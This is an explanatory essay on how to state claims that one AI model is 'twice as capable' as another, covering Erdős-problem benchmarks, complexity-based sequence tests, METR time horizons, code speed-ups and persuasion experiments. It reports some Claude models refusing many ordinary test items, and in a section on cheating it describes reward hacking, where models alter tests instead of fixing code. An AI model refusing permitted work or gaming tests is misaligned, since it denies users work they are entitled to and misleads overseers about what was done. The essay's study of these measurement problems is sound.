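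There is good evidence that leading models began to improve faster at mathematics, programming and similar tasks during 2024, since several measures agree and the timing fits the arrival of reasoning models. The evidence is much weaker for capability in general. A better test would follow old and new models on one fixed, varied set of tasks, neither so hard nor so easy that either group scores near 0% or 100%. WeirdML comes closest among the four, but it is only one benchmark and covers one field, so its steady trend can't show whether general capability began to improve faster.

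## Tests that no person can pass

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can only tell models apart using benchmarks that some of those models still fail. As models improve, people have to write harder questions, and eventually no person can answer them. Such a test can still be marked reliably, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the two factors of 8,633 takes a lot of trial division, but anyone told that they are 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication.

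The advantage is less certain when the answer is a written argument. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three language models wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems and then judged their own steps, while human annotators decided which steps were right. On all but a few problems, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. The second share is easy to exceed, since a model could match it by approving every step. A test for systems beyond human level therefore needs answers that a fixed rule can check.

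### Open research problems

Some unsolved problems in mathematics ask for an object, such as a polynomial with a stated property, that a short program can test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of these problems, each with its own checking program. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom point out several drawbacks. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement instead. When a problem does ask for an object, the object may not exist, and Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems in its set have no solution. The checking programs can also be wrong. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs would have missed correct solutions.

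Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that a model has to prove or disprove. They come from Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician who left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Bloom catalogues on a website. In August 2026, 652 of them were still open, and Bloom chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. Each conjecture is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The checker accepts only a proof of the exact original statement or its negation from Lean's standard axioms, so a model gets no credit for proving a similar one.

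Each model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's run cost roughly $20,000. Further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

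### From zero to two

If one model scores 2 out of 68 and another scores 0, their scores have no ratio, because 2 can't be divided by 0. Estimating the underlying success rates doesn't help much. The 95% interval is 0% to about 5% for the model that scored 0 and 0.4% to 10% for the model that scored 2, so the ratio between their true rates could be almost anything.

There is better evidence that Astra is stronger than the others. It solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, at no more than $271 per solution, so luck explains little of its score. The other four models all failed both problems, though each had only one attempt per problem.

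The count also depends on the budget. Astra disproved a third conjecture during the scored run, but the attempt cost $405, which was over the $300 limit. The software let it continue because it was calculating the cost using an older model's lower prices, and Adamczewski and Bloom later excluded the result. With a $500 limit, the same run would have scored three instead of two.

Even a larger count would not give a meaningful multiple, because nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is. Bloom set no upper limit on difficulty, and he and Adamczewski acknowledge that some problems may have surprisingly simple solutions. Others might be impossible to settle from Lean's axioms. Similar percentages on different sets of problems don't imply similar ability either. An earlier AI system resolved 9 of 353 statements of Erdős problems, or 2.5%, which is close to Astra's 2.9%, but nobody had selected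 those 353 for difficulty or interest.

Some of the problems are also related. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea could conceivably solve all seven. Three more cover the possible answers (5, 6 and 7) to the question of how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart match. Proving any one of these answers disproves the other two, so one discovery could earn three marks.

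Lean makes the marking reliable, but it also requires the system to write its proof in code. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, the written proof took 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the proof relied on. A system could therefore be much better at mathematics but score no higher because it is no better at writing proofs in Lean.

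Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Later models may be trained on these proofs, so Epoch AI's remedy is to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. If all 17 are dropped, 51 remain, and Astra's benchmark score falls to zero because both of the problems it solved are among the 17. A newer model that solves even one of the remaining problems would again be "infinitely" better than Astra.

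### Exams written by an AI

*Measuring ASI*, an essay from 2026, proposes that the AI should test people. According to the essay, a system is obviously an artificial superintelligence (ASI) if it can write questions that no human expert can answer, even with search engines and other software, and if it has answers that people can verify once they see them. The Canary Institute took up the idea and suggested that some recent results in mathematics already come close to this standard, including an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials.

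Readers objected that such questions are easy to make. Anyone with a computer can multiply two prime numbers of about 300 digits each and ask for the factors. This takes a fraction of a second, and the answer is easy to check, but nobody knows a practical way to find it. An examiner can also use a hash function, which turns a text into a short code, by choosing a text, publishing its code and asking for the text. In both cases the examiner chose the answer first, so writing the question required no exceptional intelligence. Puzzle makers routinely work this way. *ASP-Bench* (2026), a set of logic problems, built many of its hard versions by fixing a solution and then adding constraints around it.

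A later addition to the essay requires the AI to solve its own exam without the answer key. A reader suggested that a different AI, or a fresh copy of the same one, should be able to solve it. Either rule excludes the planted prime factors unless the system can factor such numbers. But the evidence of ability then comes from solving the problem rather than writing it, which brings back the uncertainty about how hard an unsolved problem is.

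Two models' attempts to write such an exam had other flaws. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a 20-word sentence and asked people to find it from the words' first letters, its Scrabble score and the sum of its character codes. Many other sentences may meet the same conditions, so a solver cannot tell which one is wanted. Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words that it claimed to have chosen by a secret rule, but the rule it then gave did not fit the first word.

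Even a good exam of this kind can't show how many times better one system is than another. The system chooses its own questions, so it can double their number by writing variants. If two systems set exams for each other and only one can solve the other's, that system is probably better, but the result only ranks the two.

### Levin's measure of difficulty

*Artificiality's First Exam*, by José Hernández-Orallo, also starts from planted answers, but it measures how hard they are to find. In its test, C-test ONE, a model has to continue a sequence, as in an IQ test. The examiner knows the rule behind each sequence and can calculate the sequence's difficulty before anyone has solved it.

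The calculation uses a quantity called Kt, after work by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. For every description *p* that produces the right continuation, one adds the length of the description in bits, ℓ(*p*), to the logarithm of the number of steps needed to run it, τ(*p*). Kt is the smallest total:

Kt = min over *p* of [ℓ(*p*) + log₂ τ(*p*)].

The formula comes from the number of steps an exhaustive search would take. Someone who doesn't know the rule could try every possible description, starting with short ones and gradually allowing each more time. There are 2^ℓ descriptions of ℓ bits, so finding the right one takes up to about 2^ℓ × τ steps, and the logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ τ. For example, a 10-bit description that runs for 1,024 steps has a Kt of 20 and takes up to about a million steps to find.

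The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The original C-test of 1998 used a minimal computer language, in which even the names of the months would need a long program. C-test ONE uses a language model as its reference machine, so "the months backwards" can serve as a program. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to encode it, given the probabilities the model assigns to its words. A phrase with a one-in-1,000 chance takes about 10 bits, and a more predictable phrase takes fewer. The number of steps is the number of tokens the model generates before it finishes.

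### One defensible continuation

A sequence can have several reasonable continuations. After *a, b, b, c, c*, the next letter is *c* if the *n*th letter appears *n* times, but *d* if every letter after *a* appears twice. The paper excludes such items. A language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes the rules and proposes rivals that fit the terms shown but continue differently. If a rival's description is nearly as short as the intended rule's, the examiner shows more terms. The required difference, about 21 bits for the main reference model, is the length of the shortest exception, such as "except for the next term". Some rivals always remain, because a sufficiently contrived rule can fit any continuation, but they are clearly more complicated than the intended rule.

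*Artificiality's First Exam* criticises *SuperARC*, another test based on complexity, for lacking this safeguard. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, also aims for a measure that does not depend on human performance, but according to Hernández-Orallo, its mostly binary sequences allow competing answers.

### A weaker model as examiner

The examiner then has to show that the rule works. The main reference model is Qwen3-14B, a small model that fits on a modest graphics processor. One item begins *yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5*. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B could not continue it. With the hint "nth month", it got 4 of the next 20 terms right, and with "Month names reversed", it got all 20. The second hint counts for 39.5 bits and the run's 1,792 tokens add 10.8, so the item has a difficulty of 50.3 bits.

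The small model can certify questions for stronger models because it can follow the rule even though it can't find it. The difficulty is only an upper limit, because a hint with fewer bits might also work. In this example, "Months reversed" would have used 1.5 fewer bits and might well have worked, but nobody tried it.

Harder items need longer instructions. In one item, each term is a snooker ball and a number. To get the number, the solver multiplies the ball's value by its position in the sequence, squares the result, adds up the digits, adds the position, reverses the digits and halves the result if it is even. The fourth ball is brown, worth 4 points, so the steps give 16, 256, 13, 17 and 71. Qwen3-14B could follow the full rule, which gave the item a difficulty of 302.9 bits. All twelve models that took the test failed it, mostly getting the colours right and the numbers wrong.

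### Results for twelve models

The pipeline produced 151 items, of which Qwen3-14B certified 51. The models tested ranged from OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had three attempts per item and had to get the next five terms right. Harder items had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success rate. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%. For the ten models that also have an ECI score, ability and ECI had a rank correlation of +0.76.

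These correlations support ranking the sequences by difficulty, but not claiming that one is twice as difficult as another. Rank correlations ignore the distances between values, so squaring every difficulty would not change them. The number of characters in the optimal description of the whole sequence does nearly as well as Kt, with a correlation of −0.70, and leaving out the running time changes the correlation for Kt only from −0.79 to −0.78.

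GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate falls below one-third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item is at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between these two points a "supra-intelligence window" because it leaves room to test stronger systems. But it contains only ten items. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 27% of its attempts at these items. It solved two of the ten on most attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%. The method can produce questions that today's models usually fail, but ten are too few to measure how much better a successor is.

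The scores of some Claude models also include answers from more than one model. These Claude models refused many items, so the test used versions that pass refused requests to another model, which seems to have written about two-fifths of the replies credited to Claude Fable 5.1.

### One more bit or twice the bits

On this scale, "twice as good" could mean twice the search effort, which is one more bit, or twice as many bits, which squares the effort. Going from 20 to 40 bits, for example, takes the search from about a million steps to about a trillion. Gemini 3.8 Flash has an ability of 143 bits, only 2% higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash's 140, but the difference corresponds to eight times the search effort. Small errors in bits also become large errors in effort. Changing one assumption in the fitted curves can move an ability by up to 6 bits, which is a factor of 64 in effort.

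The result also depends on the reference model. For two models in the table, the estimated ability is the midpoint between the difficulties at which the model's fitted success rate is two-thirds and one-third.

| Reference model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Ratio of bits | Search effort multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 160 | 77 | 2.1 | about 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3-8B | 239 | 125 | 1.9 | about 10³⁴ |
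| Phi-4-reasoning | 152 | 98 | 1.5 | about 10¹⁶ |

Measured in bits, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly twice as able as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with either Qwen model as the reference, but one and a half times as able with Phi-4-reasoning. Chance may explain some of this variation, since Qwen3-8B certified only 32 items and Phi-4-reasoning 38. Qwen3-8B's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is also an extrapolation, because its hardest item is at 190 bits. The multiples of search effort differ by 18 orders of magnitude, so they are useless for comparing these two models.

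### Testing the zero and the unit

The theory behind Kt doesn't guarantee a true zero. For ordinary computers, it shows only that the lengths of two machines' shortest descriptions differ by at most a constant, so changing the reference model could add an offset as well as change the unit.

The paper therefore compares the twelve models' abilities under each pair of reference models. The fitted lines miss zero by only 7, 1 and 3 bits, and each uncertainty interval includes zero. Abilities under Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B. These results are encouraging, but the analysis favours a line through zero because two of the models have abilities near zero under every reference model, and the fitted curves include artificial data points that assume every model succeeds at zero difficulty. Without the two weak models, the lines are still compatible with passing through zero,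 but the intervals are wider.

The check also tests only the zero. If we squared every ability, the factor of 1.46 would become 2.1, but the line would still pass through zero. By Stevens's quick test, the check therefore doesn't show whether the units are equal. The argument for equal units is that each bit doubles the search effort, but the effort per bit also depends on the reference model. One bit under Qwen3-14B corresponds on average to 1.46 bits under Qwen3-8B, which multiplies the effort by 2.75 instead of 2. The systems that take the test probably don't search in this way either. Twice the bits is the safer of the two meanings of doubling to report, together with the name of the reference model.

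The difficulty of individual items varies much more across reference models than average abilities do. The month puzzle has a difficulty of 50 bits under Qwen3-14B, 114 under Qwen3-8B and 128 under Phi-4-reasoning, because Qwen3-14B needed only a three-word hint and the other two models needed the full rule. Another item has a difficulty of 66 bits under Qwen3-14B and 8 under Phi-4-reasoning. How many times harder one of these puzzles is than another therefore depends on the reference model.

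C-test ONE is also narrow, since every item is a sequence in English and most of the knowledge it requires comes from Western culture. Its agreement with ECI suggests that it measures something more general, but the ten models compared differ widely in strength, which makes agreement more likely. The agreement is weaker evidence about comparisons between leading models of similar strength. Claude Sonnet 5 solved one 200.7-bit item in all three attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, although GPT-5.6 Sol has the higher overall ability. That success is hard to interpret, because the 60 terms shown contain repeated blocks, and a model could find the next five by copying the pattern without discovering the rule.

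## Length of task as the measure

Unlike ECI points, hours form a ratio scale, so a ten-hour task is twice as long as a five-hour one. A model's time horizon, as METR calls it, is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Ho and colleagues used this measure to check their index.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Doubling every seven months means about 3.3-fold growth a year, while doubling every four months, the pace in more recent accounts, means eightfold growth. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was "getting twice as good" every seven months or so, but METR had found a doubling in task length. Whether that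 makes a model twice as good depends on how task length relates to ability or to useful work.

### How METR estimates a horizon

METR's current test set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as answering a question about the syntax of a programming language, take people a few seconds. One of the longest, which Lee puts at about 30 hours, is to repair the control program of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip.

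METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, about four people typically attempt each task, but 29% of the tasks have no valid measured time and use an expert's estimate instead.

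Each model then attempts every task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. The time the model takes doesn't count. A task has to be a single piece of work, so METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Models usually do worse on longer tasks. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*),

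where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. A more able model has a higher *a*, and *b* sets how quickly its odds fall each time the task length doubles. This is an item response model in which human time stands in for difficulty. The 50% horizon is the length at which the odds are even, where log₂(*t*) = *a*/*b*.

### Fitting and reading a curve

Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at 8-hour tasks. Its odds of passing are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so they fall by a factor of 16 while the length rises by a factor of 16. On the fitted curve, each doubling of length therefore halves the odds. Two doublings from 30 minutes bring the odds to even, so the 50% horizon is 2 hours. The 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With results at many lengths, no curve passes through every point, so a computer looks for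 the one that makes the observed passes and failures most likely.

The table compares this model with a successor whose curve has the same slope and whose 50% horizon is 4 hours.

| Human time | Older model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 11% | 20% |

Doubling the horizon has doubled the odds of success at every task length. If the curves were steeper, the same doubling would multiply the odds by more than two.

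A model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours can succeed consistently on some 2-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks are in which group can get a success rate well above 50%.

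A model's horizon can also fall when its results improve, because one slope has to fit both very short and very long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some short tasks. Changing those failures to successes in the data lowers its horizon by about a quarter, because the curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

### Twice the horizon, twice as capable?

On METR's corrected figures, the 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, a factor of about 2.5. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would outweigh all earlier progress in AI, and Opus 4.6 would be eight times as capable as the professionals METR hired, whose own horizon is about an hour and a half.

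The Opus 4.6 figure is unusually high and very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon, the step to Opus 4.6 is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the problem doesn't depend on that model, because the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 also exceeds all earlier progress, on both the 50% and the 80% horizon. This happens whenever a quantity more than doubles in one step.

One proposed explanation is that the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time by the same factor, a model that improves in equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions support this. The times are roughly lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), and a more able person tends to need a constant fraction of the time a less able person needs. METR's results also fit this pattern,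 with the horizon roughly doubling for each rise of about 6 percentage points in the share of its tasks that a model completes.

On this account, the logarithm of the horizon is a better guide to ability. According to Lee, GPT-2 could do tasks of about two seconds, so the horizon doubled about 13 times between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. It doubled 1.3 times between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so that step was a tenth as large as the earlier progress, which is much easier to believe.

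Log time has no true zero, though, so it can at best be an interval scale, and its ratios depend on the unit of time. Opus 4.6 is 16% ahead when the two Opus horizons are measured in minutes (base-2 logarithms of 8.2 and 9.5) and 57% ahead when they are measured in hours (2.3 and 3.6).

Doubling a time horizon is harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* refits METR's data with a flexible curve relating task length to difficulty for AI, and finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicts held-out results better than METR's straight line does.

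### Hours as a unit of paid work

Employers pay for labour by the hour, so one could argue that hours are the right unit for economic use, regardless of how they relate to ability. A contractor who can take on two-day jobs is worth more than one who can only take on one-day jobs. If the question is what work a system can take over, the exponential growth in task length may be real and not just a result of how much longer people take on harder tasks.

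But the horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and the amount of work the model completes depends on which tasks the employer has. Suppose a company has 80 half-hour jobs, 20 two-hour jobs and 5 eight-hour jobs, or 40 hours of each. With the success rates in the table above, the older model would complete 60 hours of work on average and its successor about 76. Doubling the horizon here increases completed work by only 26%, even if failed attempts cost the company nothing. The increase is closer to a doubling when most jobs are much longer than either horizon. For example, the successor completes 1.8 times as many 16-hour jobs as the older model.

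METR's task times also reflect how long a newcomer would take. METR compares its workers to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project, and says its times probably overstate what an expert would need in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from late 2026, cites estimates that the gap is up to tenfold. An eight-hour task on METR's scale might then take the regular maintainer less than an hour, so a company that multiplied the horizon by its own engineers' wages would greatly overvalue the model.

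Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic marking. The essay puts the 80% horizon for research work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Extrapolations from METR's measure suggest horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the remaining gap may be due to differences in how the companies and METR estimate human time.

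OpenAI's data also show how much a multiple can depend on the chosen success rate. *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for the company's agents on real research tasks in March and October 2026. The rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take them four to eight hours. One can draw a logistic curve through each month's two results, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

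| Estimated from OpenAI's figures | March | October | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 |

The 80% horizons are rough estimates because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the data. But the October curve is flatter, so progress looks much smaller to someone who needs reliable work. On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so the choice between them matters less there.

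Neither figure is very informative about work that has to succeed nearly every time. Estimating a 99% horizon would take hundreds of varied short tasks with almost no defects. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could succeed on more than 98% of them, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### When models outgrow the timed tasks

Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 take people 8 hours or longer and only 5 take 16 hours or longer. METR's estimates spread out near this ceiling because locating the point where success drops to 50% requires long tasks that the model fails. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

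METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to time. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and four attempts cost at least $32,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs to attempt one.

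The human times are uncertain for shorter tasks as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated how this uncertainty affects the models' horizons. If the times were wrong by as much as workers typically differ from one another, every horizon could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

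The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor also multiplies both models' horizons by that factor, so their ratio doesn't change. "Twice the horizon" can therefore be more reliable than either horizon. The ratio changes if the error grows with task length, for instance because METR gave the harder tasks to stronger workers. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

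Even if more people were timed, the measure would still record only whether a model passes, not whether it did the job better or faster than a person. A program that runs twice as fast as the best human solution gets the same pass as one that barely meets the requirement. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but that speed does not affect the horizon. Once two models pass all the timed tasks, one could do far better work than the other without getting a longer horizon.

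Some tasks have no human completion time. No person had solved the Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra solved, so nobody could have timed a person solving them. Very long projects are also hard to time because people usually do them in teams. A task that twelve specialists finish in a month takes a year of labour, but one person might never finish it. Experts have to estimate the hours for such work, and a horizon based on their estimates no longer compares AI with measured human performance.

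METR has since moved in this direction with newer evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says the update adds more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which human times are estimates. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A longer horizon in coding would be poor evidence that a model had improved at either task.

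### Passing without doing the work

A model can pass a task by exploiting the scoring program, for example by changing the tests instead of fixing the code. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

For some models, how to score cheating matters more than any other decision. In June 2026, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon as 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Compared with Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, that is slightly shorter, about six times as long or more than 22 times as long. The two higher figures are also far above 16 hours, the longest horizon METR trusts its suite to measure.

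Every way of scoring a cheated run has a drawback. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as a failure treats the model as unable to do a task it might have managed honestly. Leaving the run out avoids both errors but can bias the sample, since models may cheat mostly on tasks they find hard. An employer who needs finished work should count cheating as failure, because a program that passes its tests without doing the job has no value. Someone assessing what a model might be able to do should report the range of results these methods give.

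### Wording a claim about a doubled horizon

"The horizon doubled" is a fair claim if both models were tested on the same version of the suite, their horizons were measured at the same success rate and with the same rule for handling cheating, and both horizons fall within the range of tasks whose lengths are well measured. On the current suite, that means below 16 hours, and estimates near that limit are already poor.

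The version of a time horizon estimate matters because METR revises its estimates. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, and in March 2026 it corrected a fitting error. Becker's 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 seems to predate that correction. Dividing it by the corrected 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 gives a multiple of 3.0 instead of 2.5.

The claim also needs an interval for the ratio. An assessor can draw a new random sample of tasks from the suite, with repeats allowed, fit both models' curves again and record the ratio. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios gives the interval. This is better than comparing the models' separate intervals, which overstates the uncertainty because both depend on the same tasks and human times. If the interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 4, the newer model's horizon is longer, but the ratio could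 plausibly be below or above two.

A claim about time horizon should also name the field it covers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

A careful writer could say of the two Claude models that, on METR's software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, the estimated length of task that Opus 4.6 completes half the time is 719 minutes, about 2.5 times the 293 minutes for Opus 4.5. The writer would also give the interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5 to 66 hours. Its lower end is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, so these figures make a longer horizon likely but don't establish a doubling.

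## Speed, cost and output

METR's time horizon does not measure how quickly a model finishes, how much it costs to run or how far its work exceeds the passing standard. Running times, costs and counts of finished work can capture these differences, and all of them are ratio scales. But a large multiple on one of these measures often comes with a small multiple on another.

### A program that runs 52 times as fast

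Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model repeatedly rewrites and times the code, which has to keep passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

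These multiples depend heavily on the starting code. Suppose it takes 520 seconds to run, Opus 4's version takes 173, the researcher's 130 and Mythos Preview's 10. If the starting code had been more efficient and taken only 260 seconds, the same final versions would have speed-ups half as large, at 1.5, 2 and 26. Mythos Preview's version would still run about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's and 13 times as fast as the researcher's. Anthropic advises readers to compare the results with one another and not to rely on the absolute multiple, which it says does not carry over to real training runs.

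Even the factor of 17 compares the speed of two programs, not the skill that went into them. Replacing one slow loop can make a program ten times as fast, while a week of careful tuning may add 20%. The hardware also limits the possible improvement, because it needs some minimum time for the calculation, though nobody may know what that minimum is. If it were 8 seconds, no successor to Mythos Preview could improve on its 10 seconds by more than a factor of 1.25.

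A fair ratio also requires similar budgets. Anthropic describes a safety research problem on which two researchers took about a week to close about 23% of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, or 4.2 times as much, but used 800 combined working hours and about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, they closed more of the gap per hour than the agents did. That comparison is unfair to the agents, though, because the last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close.

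### Three times the donations

Persuasion also has no agreed maximum, and researchers can measure it in money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Participants had a text conversation with the model, a canvasser or, in the control group, an AI that discussed an unrelated topic. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence, about 3.2 times as much.

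That ratio covers only the increase over the control group. If the control group gave 40 pence on average, the charity would receive 46.6 pence per conversation with a canvasser and 61.3 pence per conversation with the model, which is only 1.3 times as much. The ratio is also imprecise because the canvassers' effect is small and uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Together, the published intervals imply a ratio between roughly 2 and 11, which supports a claim of "at least twice the increase" fairly well, but not a precise multiple.

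Other outcomes give other multiples. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far a conversation moved people's views on a policy. Canvassers from the same firm moved them by 6.9 percentage points and the AI systems by 12.8, or 1.9 times as much. The researchers asked participants in the attitude experiments again five to ten months later. Across all these experiments, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The ratio rose from 1.8 to nearly 5, even though the AI systems' lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The later ratio means little, because the human effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months later.

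Much of the advantage in changing attitudes seems to come from speed. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while champion debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. This may not matter to a campaign that works through online chats. But the experiment is poor evidence that the AI systems argue better word for word, or that they would raise three times as much money door to door.

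### Why half the cost is not twice the quality

To compare costs at equal quality, an assessor sets a standard of work and finds the cheapest way for each system to meet it. Costa treats capability as separate from price-performance and from algorithmic efficiency, the amount of a resource needed for a fixed level of performance. The cost ratio depends on the standard chosen. A new system might summarise a contract acceptably for 5 cents when the old one needed 10 cents, which halves the cost. If the new system can also draft an acceptable contract for $3, but the old one can't at any price, there is no cost ratio for drafting.

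If the price of a system halves, a buyer can make two attempts at each problem for the same money. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, two attempts succeed 36% of the time, which is 1.8 times as often as one. If the chance is 60%, two attempts succeed 84% of the time, which is only 1.4 times as often. To benefit from the second attempt, the buyer also needs a way to recognise the right answer. A second attempt doesn't help with a problem that the system can never solve, but a better system might solve it. Halving the price doubles the useful output only for a buyer with plenty of jobs that the system already does well enough, because the same money then pays for twice as many of them.

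The price has to cover the whole job, including the time people spend checking the system's work. If the system costs $2 per job and checking the result takes $18 of an employee's time, halving the system's price reduces the total from $20 to $19, a saving of 5%.

Effective compute also measures the resources needed for equal performance, since it counts the computing power that the old algorithms would have needed. Doubling it reduces errors by only about 10% under the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues used, in which halving the errors takes about 90 times the compute.

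Developers can use a gain in effective compute to run more copies of a system, run them faster or make each one more able. In the Redwood Research essay on effective compute, Greenblatt imagines a company that runs 20,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed, which provides as much labour as a million people. He guesses that after six tenfold increases in effective compute, the company could run 20 million at 200 times human speed, as much labour as 4 billion people. The quantity of labour would have grown 4,000-fold, while effective compute would have grown a million-fold. In his example, the rest of the gain makes each copy more able, and there is no simple way to convert that into a number of extra copies.

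### Output with and without AI

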